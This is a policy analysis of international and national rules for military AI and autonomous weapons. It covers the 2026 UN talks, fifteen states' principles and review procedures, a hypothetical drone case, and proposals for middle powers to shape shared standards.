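| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the week-long UN talks. Magnus Løvold, who campaigns for legal limits on weapons, describes the rest of the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By Thursday evening, the main parts of the majority's proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday, the proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand, and then a protocol again. Treaty supporters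 next offered an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption.

Under the draft on the screen at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the group would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. This account comes from Løvold, who plainly wanted a treaty and was writing about closed meetings, partly from what delegates told him. The adopted document supports his account of the result, but it does not name the objecting states or give their reasons. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel with Russia and the United States as opponents.

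According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's summary of the final document, the expert group will spend two years writing an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons. It will also examine whether states need to codify or develop the law. Its 2028 report is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must agree on that recommendation by consensus. The parties failed to adopt the conference's agenda or its rules of procedure.

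Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought". They kept their vetoes, but the United States had also asked for an openly non-binding text and five years to work on it. The conference left the legal form open and allowed two years. The group must also now write the instrument itself, whereas its previous mandate asked only for elements of one. The Swiss foreign ministry therefore had some grounds for calling the result a "significant step forward", in a statement quoted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. But the new mandate does not oblige any state to accept a prohibition, and the disagreement that defeated the conference will remain in 2028.

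Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. Jurist more cautiously describes them as supporting one or being open to negotiating one, and a government that is open to negotiations can still reject a particular ban once it sees the wording. Even so, 98 is far more than the 45 states that endorsed the latest REAIM text, although a treaty would place more obligations on them. Some governments evidently decline to endorse voluntary principles for reasons other than a dislike of limits.

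Pakistan said the conference faced "one defining decision that makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". If treaty supporters agree, they can pursue one outside the convention.

### Leaving the consensus forum

States can get around a veto by negotiating through the General Assembly. They did this to create the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, after consensus-based talks had failed. In the 2023 debate, the Cuban delegate still complained that the Assembly had adopted the treaty "through a premature vote". Willing states can also meet on their own, as they did on land mines and cluster munitions.

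Either method could produce a treaty with real prohibitions, but the states with the most advanced weapons could ignore it. The treaty banning nuclear weapons had 74 parties by October 2025, none of them nuclear-armed. The land mine ban is a more hopeful precedent because it spread without the great powers, but several countries were reportedly planning to leave it in 2025. Members of a ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure to leave whenever they felt threatened by a neighbour outside it.

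Japan would face that situation from the start. In its 2024 submission to the UN, as quoted by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, Japan asked for "effective rules", not legally binding provisions, and said that states with advanced technology had to take part. Russia and North Korea voted against the October 2026 resolution, and China abstained. A protocol without these three neighbours would restrict Japan's forces but not theirs. South Korea could make the same argument about North Korea, and Ukraine about Russia.

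### Whether national principles help or hinder a treaty

There are good reasons to expect a country with its own principles to come to support binding rules. A ministry that has already written down a limit has done part of the legal and technical work, and a treaty that repeats the limit adds little to its obligations. France is the best example, since it renounced fully autonomous weapons in 2019 and joined the European proposal for a ban in 2022. Belgium agreed to NATO's six principles in 2021 and was asking for a protocol in 2026. National texts also give negotiators wording to use. The expert group's passages on automation bias, biased data and disabling a weapon address topics that the Political Declaration had already addressed in 2023, so diplomats did not have to invent these ideas in Geneva.

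The opposing argument is that principles give a government something to offer in place of a treaty. Australia used its system of control this way. In November 2026, the United States made a similar case for the whole CCW, recommending a voluntary text that states could apply immediately. A minister who can show parliament a set of principles and a review procedure faces less pressure to explain why the country has not backed a binding rule.

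The pattern across states seems to support this second argument. Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States have published some of the most detailed national rules, and all four sponsored the main alternative to the draft protocol. Kazakhstan and Pakistan, which have called for binding rules, do not appear to have published anything comparable for their own forces. But armed forces that develop advanced weapons have reasons to write principles for them and to avoid treaties that restrict them, so the pattern could exist even if the principles had no influence.

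The order of events supports that explanation. Australia defended its position in Geneva in 2019 but adopted official principles only in 2026. Japan told the UN that it preferred non-binding rules a year before it published its guideline. The principles therefore cannot have caused either country's refusal, though they may have made it easier to defend afterwards. The American record also supports this explanation. The Pentagon's 2020 principles were in place when the United States supported the 2023 resolution, and they had not been formally withdrawn when a new government opposed the 2025 resolution.

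Japan is the clearest example of a government that stays free to loosen its own rules by refusing to be bound by a treaty. Test A-2 in its defence ministry's review already rules out lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement. A protocol banning only those weapons would not stop any project that the test allows, but it would prevent the ministry from loosening the test on its own.

The United States is right that voluntary rules are easier to update, and software changes faster than governments can ratify amendments. The same flexibility allowed the Pentagon in January 2026 to authorize a board to waive the department's non-statutory requirements. A government can also leave a treaty, but it has to announce its withdrawal, which under the land-mine treaty takes effect at least six months later.

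## What the states copied, changed and left out

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty have still published very similar principles for military AI. They differ much more in who applies the principles and whether that person can reject a weapon.

### Three comparisons of the texts

The widest comparison, and the least focused on the military, is Anand and Deng's *Towards Responsible AI in Defence* (2023), written for UNIDIR. They listed the principles of eleven international organisations, then searched all 193 UN member states for official principles and found them in 26. They counted a principle even if it appeared only in the explanation of another.

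Only the United States and Britain had principles written specifically for defence. The other texts were civilian but did not rule out military use, so the counts mostly reflect what governments want from AI in general. Impartiality, meaning the avoidance of unintended bias, appeared in 25 of the 26. Explainability appeared in 21, human oversight in 19 and compliance with law in 18. Nine states held that nobody should develop AI to harm or deceive humans, a principle that armies could not apply to weapons such as missiles.

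Redundancy was the rarest principle, appearing in only two states' texts. Under it, users should not rely too heavily on AI and should be able to carry on if it fails. For an army that expects jamming and cyberattacks, redundancy may matter more than most of the popular principles.

Goussac and Boulanin used a smaller and more military-focused sample of nine documents from 2019 to 2025. Four are national texts, from France, the United States, Britain and Japan. The other five are the Political Declaration and texts from the European Parliament, NATO, the Seoul summit and a 2025 AI summit in Paris. They ranked seven groups of principles from most to least common.

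Liivoja examined seven texts, including those of the United States, Britain, Singapore and NATO, to see whether each principle repeats existing law, interprets it or goes beyond it. The table combines his findings with Goussac and Boulanin's ranking.

| Principle, from most to least common | Relation to existing law |
|---|---|
| Reliability, safety and security | No express duty, but forces can hardly take the precautions IHL requires with an unreliable weapon |
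| Traceability, explainability and understanding | No duty to understand the technology in depth, but users must know what a weapon can and cannot do |
| Responsibility and accountability | Overlaps with law, since states must prosecute grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions |
| Effects on humans, equitability and bias mitigation | Goes further, covering many harms besides those to civilians in attacks |
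| Lawfulness | Restates law |
| Governability | Goes further, though an off switch can help forces cancel an unlawful attack |
| Human role | IHL does not specify how much a person must do |

Lawfulness is the only principle that just restates the law. Liivoja thinks listing it is still useful, because it shows that obeying the law is only one part of responsible use. The other principles add to the law, at least on paper. For example, an AI system that keeps causing friendly fire breaks no rule of IHL, but it would fail on governability.

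The principles add least on how much human involvement the law requires, the question that divides governments most. Liivoja doubts that any of the seven texts clarifies this, and finds that phrases such as "appropriate human involvement" raise as many questions as they answer. He suspects that no general rule could be more precise and still suit every AI system. None of the texts has a separate principle of predictability, although the draft protocol to the CCW includes it.

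These rankings depend partly on how researchers classify the wording. Goussac and Boulanin put well-defined uses under governability, while the Pentagon and Liivoja put them under reliability. Anand and Deng treat the ability to switch a system off as part of human oversight. Human oversight is common in their sample, while governability ranks second to last in the SIPRI table. The safest conclusion is that reliability, some form of explainability and human responsibility are close to universal in military texts. Redundancy and predictability are rare, and the ability to switch a system off often isn't listed separately.

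### Fifteen states side by side

The Article 36 reviews in the table test only whether a weapon is lawful and do not apply ethics principles.

| State | Source of text | Main change | Responsible office | Power to refuse | Known effect | Binding rules abroad | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Own text, close to American and NATO wording | Adds human-centricity; covers decision-support software | Senior officers in 17 organisations | Senior civil servant or ministers for the gravest risks; Article 36 | No changed project disclosed | Co-sponsored the American-led alternative | Kept its directive |
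| France | Own ethics committee; NATO | Refuses "fully autonomous" weapons, narrowly defined | Ethics committee, advisory only | Article 36 | None disclosed | Backs a narrow ban | Kept its refusal |
| Netherlands | NATO | Adds "meaningful human control", undefined | Data protection officer and security authority | Article 36 | None disclosed | Joined the European proposal for a ban | Plans to co-host the next REAIM summit |
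| Australia | Civilian policy and allied wording | An Accountable Officer for each capability | Defence AI Centre | Article 36 | Trials of an earlier, voluntary method | Has called a ban premature | Published its first official principles |
| Canada | NATO | Plans to use a civilian risk framework | AI centre | Article 36 | None disclosed | Has hedged | Still no public national principles |
| Japan | American principles and its own UN paper | Turns principles into a review of research | Ministry review meetings | Ministry cancels projects that fail the legal and policy review; Article 36 | Wording appears in a call for drone research | Prefers non-binding rules | New AI policy; research guideline unchanged |
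| South Korea | Seoul Blueprint | Almost none | Defense Data and AI Committee | Article 36 | None disclosed | Calls them premature | New principles cover civilian AI only |
| India | Own defence scientists | Technical tests; no principle on human responsibility | Defence research organisation (DRDO) | None published | None disclosed | Accepts regulation under national control | Did not endorse the REAIM text |
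| Singapore | Own text, using shared terms | Ties each principle to a risk | None named | None published | Says principles "informed" development | Supports multilateral rules | Endorsed the REAIM text |
| Israel | No published ethics text | – | None known | None published | – | Opposed recent UN resolutions | Did not endorse the REAIM text |
| Türkiye | NATO and the Political Declaration | None published | None known | None published | None disclosed | Abstained in 2023 and 2025 | Endorsed the REAIM text |
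| Ukraine | REAIM; own rule for drones | Bans fully autonomous operation | Brave1, for products it funds or sells | Brave1 review; Article 36 | No rejected product disclosed | Has not opposed UN resolutions | Endorsed the REAIM text |
| Pakistan | REAIM | None published | None known | None published | None disclosed | Has sought a ban since at least 2014 | Endorsed the REAIM text |
| Belarus | No known text | – | None known | Article 36 | – | Opposed UN resolutions on autonomous weapons | Did not endorse the REAIM text |
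| Kazakhstan | No known military text | – | None known | Article 36 | – | Co-sponsored a draft protocol | Did not endorse the REAIM text |

The senior review in Directive 3000.09 is the most forceful part of the American doctrine, but it has spread the least. None of the fifteen states has published a copy of it, although Britain and Japan have created their own reviews. The 2020 principles have spread much further, but not always in full. Britain, Australia, India and Singapore have no separate principle on governability.

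No state has disclosed a weapon that it cancelled or changed because of its principles. Britain may publish case studies of how it applies its own. In December 2025 its outside ethics panel suggested that the defence ministry could highlight how it had implemented the principles, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025). The panel wanted the case studies to build trust by explaining AI products and their benefits and limitations. A cancelled project would be better evidence of restraint, but a ministry trying to build trust in its AI has little reason to choose one as a case study.

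### One drone, three procedures

Suppose a ministry wants a drone that recognises army trucks in its own video and attacks the one its operator selects. If jamming cuts the link before the operator selects one, the drone attacks the first army truck it recognises inside a set area. In early trials the software sometimes mistakes an ambulance for an army truck.

Japanese officials would first ask whether the recognition software affects a destructive function. It does, so the project would need a legal and policy review before work began. The reviewers would ask whether the concept distinguishes military from civilian vehicles and whether it leaves room for an appropriate level of human judgment when the link is down. They could decide either way on whether setting the area is enough judgment. If they rejected the concept, the ministry would cancel the project.

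If they approved it, the ministry's AI specialists would examine the drone at four points, the last just before it entered operation. They would check that it had been tested on data resembling real conditions and that it had a mechanism for operators to correct faults. Japan's Ministry of Defense also recommends an American tool that attaches two scores to each of a model's predictions, one for how confident the model is and one for how far the image lies outside the model's normal data. Engineers could use these scores to make the drone hold fire on an unfamiliar vehicle, but the guideline does not require this.

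In Australia, an Accountable Officer would have to define the drone's use, have testers evaluate it, choose how operators would control it, and document and accept the risk to ambulances. The Department of Defence requires these officers to monitor and report on how their teams detect and correct unintended harm, and lists reviews after incidents among its controls. The department sets no error rate at which an officer must reject a system. Lawyers could stop the drone through an Article 36 review if they found that forces could not use it lawfully.

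A team that also used the voluntary 2021 method would ask whether the drone could recognise a red cross. Devitt and colleagues justify this question by citing past attacks on hospitals that were on no-strike lists and displayed a protected symbol. Participants in their workshop wanted organisations to be able to "rewind" a decision after a bad outcome, so the team would have to plan what the drone records. When the Australian Department of Defence released the method, the air force's head of capability hoped to apply it to the Loyal Wingman aircraft, but no public account describes the result.

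Indian evaluators using the ETAI framework could measure the ambulance problem at least as well, for instance by counting errors on new footage. None of ETAI's five headings would require them to ask who is responsible for an attack after the link fails. No published rule lets them stop the project, and Article 36 does not bind India, but the army could still decline to buy a drone that kept hitting ambulances.

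If the ministry buys the finished drone abroad, Japan's guideline would not apply, because it covers only research and development, and only the Article 36 review would remain. Australia's policy also covers acquisition, so its officer would have the same duties as before. Japan's power to refuse is stronger, but it therefore applies to fewer weapons.

### Why the rules differ

Alliance ties best explain the vocabulary. Britain, Australia and Japan all use phrases that the Pentagon or NATO published first, and they kept using those phrases after the Pentagon left them out of its January strategy. But alliance ties do not explain the procedures, which differ even among members of the Five Eyes. Britain sends the most serious risks to a senior civil servant, Australia leaves them to the officer in charge of the capability, and Canada has published no procedure of its own.

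Military threat alone does not determine how many limits a state publishes. Israel is under serious threat and publishes few, but Japan, which has China, Russia and North Korea as neighbours, has the strictest published review of weapons research, and Ukraine bans fully autonomous operation even while at war. Canada is under much less military pressure than Japan or Ukraine and has published less. Threat probably matters more when forces apply the rules, since jamming cuts Ukrainian pilots' video links regardless of what the ministry has written.

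A strong arms industry gives a government reasons to write detailed rules and to resist binding ones. Companies want to know what they may build, and Japan's ministry wrote its guideline partly to tell them. Britain, Japan and South Korea all develop advanced weapons and have not backed a protocol. Türkiye and France are exceptions. Türkiye exports attack drones but has not published its own principles. France, a major exporter, supports a ban, but only on weapons it says it does not want.

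Domestic law and institutions best explain how states changed what they imported, which fits Acharya's concept of localisation. The French committee based its argument on the constitution and the chain of command, and Canada tied its planned framework to a federal directive on administrative decisions. Australia's Accountable Officers delegate authority under a 2013 law on public administration. The Australian scientists' questions about traceability drew on the department's existing legal duty to record its decisions.

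Among the states with national principles, those bound by Article 36 have at least one review that can rule out a weapon. India and Singapore are not bound by it and have published no equivalent. Article 36 dates from 1977 and was written without AI in mind, but it has done more to give someone the power to reject a weapon than most of the principles written since 2020.

Fifteen states are too few to separate these causes cleanly. Most of the American allies are also wealthy, have arms industries and belong to Additional Protocol I, so the effect of one trait could easily look like the effect of another.

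### The step between a principle and a contract

None of these explanations accounts for why the principles give engineers so little guidance. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) examined two sets of American guidance and the Australian method in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*. They concluded that defence organisations had moved from principles to checklists without working out what the principles require in a particular case.

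One American worksheet, for example, includes a question about whether a team has "clearly defined tasks" but no criteria for judging the answer. The Australian method lists five areas of concern without showing how to derive requirements from them. This leaves developers and operators, who may have no training in ethics, to decide what is ethically acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which software developers and students who had read a code of ethics showed no statistically significant difference in their answers from those who had not.

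If engineers make the drone hold fire whenever its software is unsure, it will spare more ambulances but let more army trucks escape. The principles of reliability and harm mitigation both apply, but neither determines how sure the software must be before the drone fires. Unless the ministry has decided how to weigh them, an engineer will choose that threshold, perhaps without seeing it as an ethical choice.

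Blanchard and colleagues list five choices that an organisation should make openly:

- which stages of a system's life the guidance covers
- whom to consult
- what accountability is meant to achieve
- what auditors should check
- how to make the system transparent and traceable

They warn that purely numerical measures tend to produce superficial compliance. They leave the choices open because they think each organisation should make its own. They also accept that detailed rules written for one case are harder to reuse in others.

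Britain has gone further than most in assigning such decisions, but it still leaves much to judgment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* leaves risk owners to decide whether the evidence about a system is adequate. That is sensible when the evidence differs between systems, but it also means two officials could look at the same ambulance figures, reach opposite decisions and both comply with the directive.

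A purchase contract could settle such questions, because it specifies what a supplier must deliver and prove. Goussac and Boulanin looked for signs that states were using contracts this way. They read policy documents, interviewed officials and held a closed workshop, with funding from the Canadian and Dutch defence ministries. They found that it "remains difficult to establish" how states carry out their commitments in faster procurement.

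In 2024 Britain adopted a faster procurement model that does not explain how responsible AI fits in. In November 2025 its defence ministry launched a trial platform, the AI Model Arena, which tests models for performance, reliability, robustness and security, all qualities that testers can benchmark. The American plan of 2022 went further in one respect by calling for standard contract language on independent testing and on what happens when forces cannot use a product in line with the principles.

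Goussac and Boulanin want ministries to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and the records a supplier must provide. This would fill part of the gap that Blanchard and colleagues describe and give outsiders something to check. An enemy could exploit a published error rate, but a ministry could publish the kinds of test it requires and keep the thresholds secret.

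### Middle powers as a bridge

In *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, Ariga (2026), of the Japan Institute of International Affairs, argues that middle powers could bring the great powers back towards shared rules. The paper contrasts two approaches to military AI. "Capability acceleration", as in the Pentagon's January strategy, measures success by how fast new tools reach the forces. "Responsible use" measures it by compliance and reduced risk, and works mostly through international meetings. Ariga thinks supporters of the two approaches are talking past each other, with different timetables and vocabularies.

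Ariga proposes working through Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and semiconductors. The United States depends on its partners for parts of those chains, including Dutch chip-making equipment and Japanese and South Korean work on chips. Ariga wants these partners to use that dependence to set common requirements for testing, record-keeping and incident reports. A company that failed to meet them could lose access to joint projects or shared computing power.

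This is more practical than another declaration because it would act before a weapon's design is fixed, and a company would lose something by ignoring it. But Japan and the United States depend on each other. Ariga acknowledges this with the example of the F-35 fighter, whose foreign operators rely on American software and logistics. A Japanese official who threatened to withhold chip technology would have to consider what the United States might withhold from Japan's aircraft.

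Washington has also reacted badly to suppliers setting conditions, as in its dispute with Anthropic and the president's June memorandum. Ariga takes the forces' continued use of Claude during the dispute as evidence that suppliers have leverage. That may be true, but Anthropic's limits did not become Pentagon policy, and a foreign government would probably meet more resistance than an American company did.

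In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Hiebert calls it "magical thinking" to believe that the great powers will give up technology that serves their interests. He still wants middle powers to write a code of conduct and keep it ready for when the great powers see its value. His plan doesn't require leverage over the great powers, but it provides no protection in the meantime.

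The middle powers are already trying to combine responsible use with faster adoption at home, so both writers oversimplify by putting them on the side of responsible use. Australia's Defence AI Centre both governs AI and speeds up its adoption, and Japan wrote its research guideline as part of a plan to use more AI. NATO sets its members targets for adopting AI but none for applying its principles. The middle powers' forces may also want fast American tools as much as the Pentagon does.

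A bridge is most likely to include requirements that both sides already want. American commanders have their own reasons to want tested software and secure data, because faulty software can kill their own troops. Ariga's technical proposals mostly cover requirements like these. They could help a British officer who has to vouch for an American model, and might restore some of the records that the June memorandum no longer requires. They would not settle whether a drone may choose its own target after losing contact, or how long an officer must spend reviewing a name.
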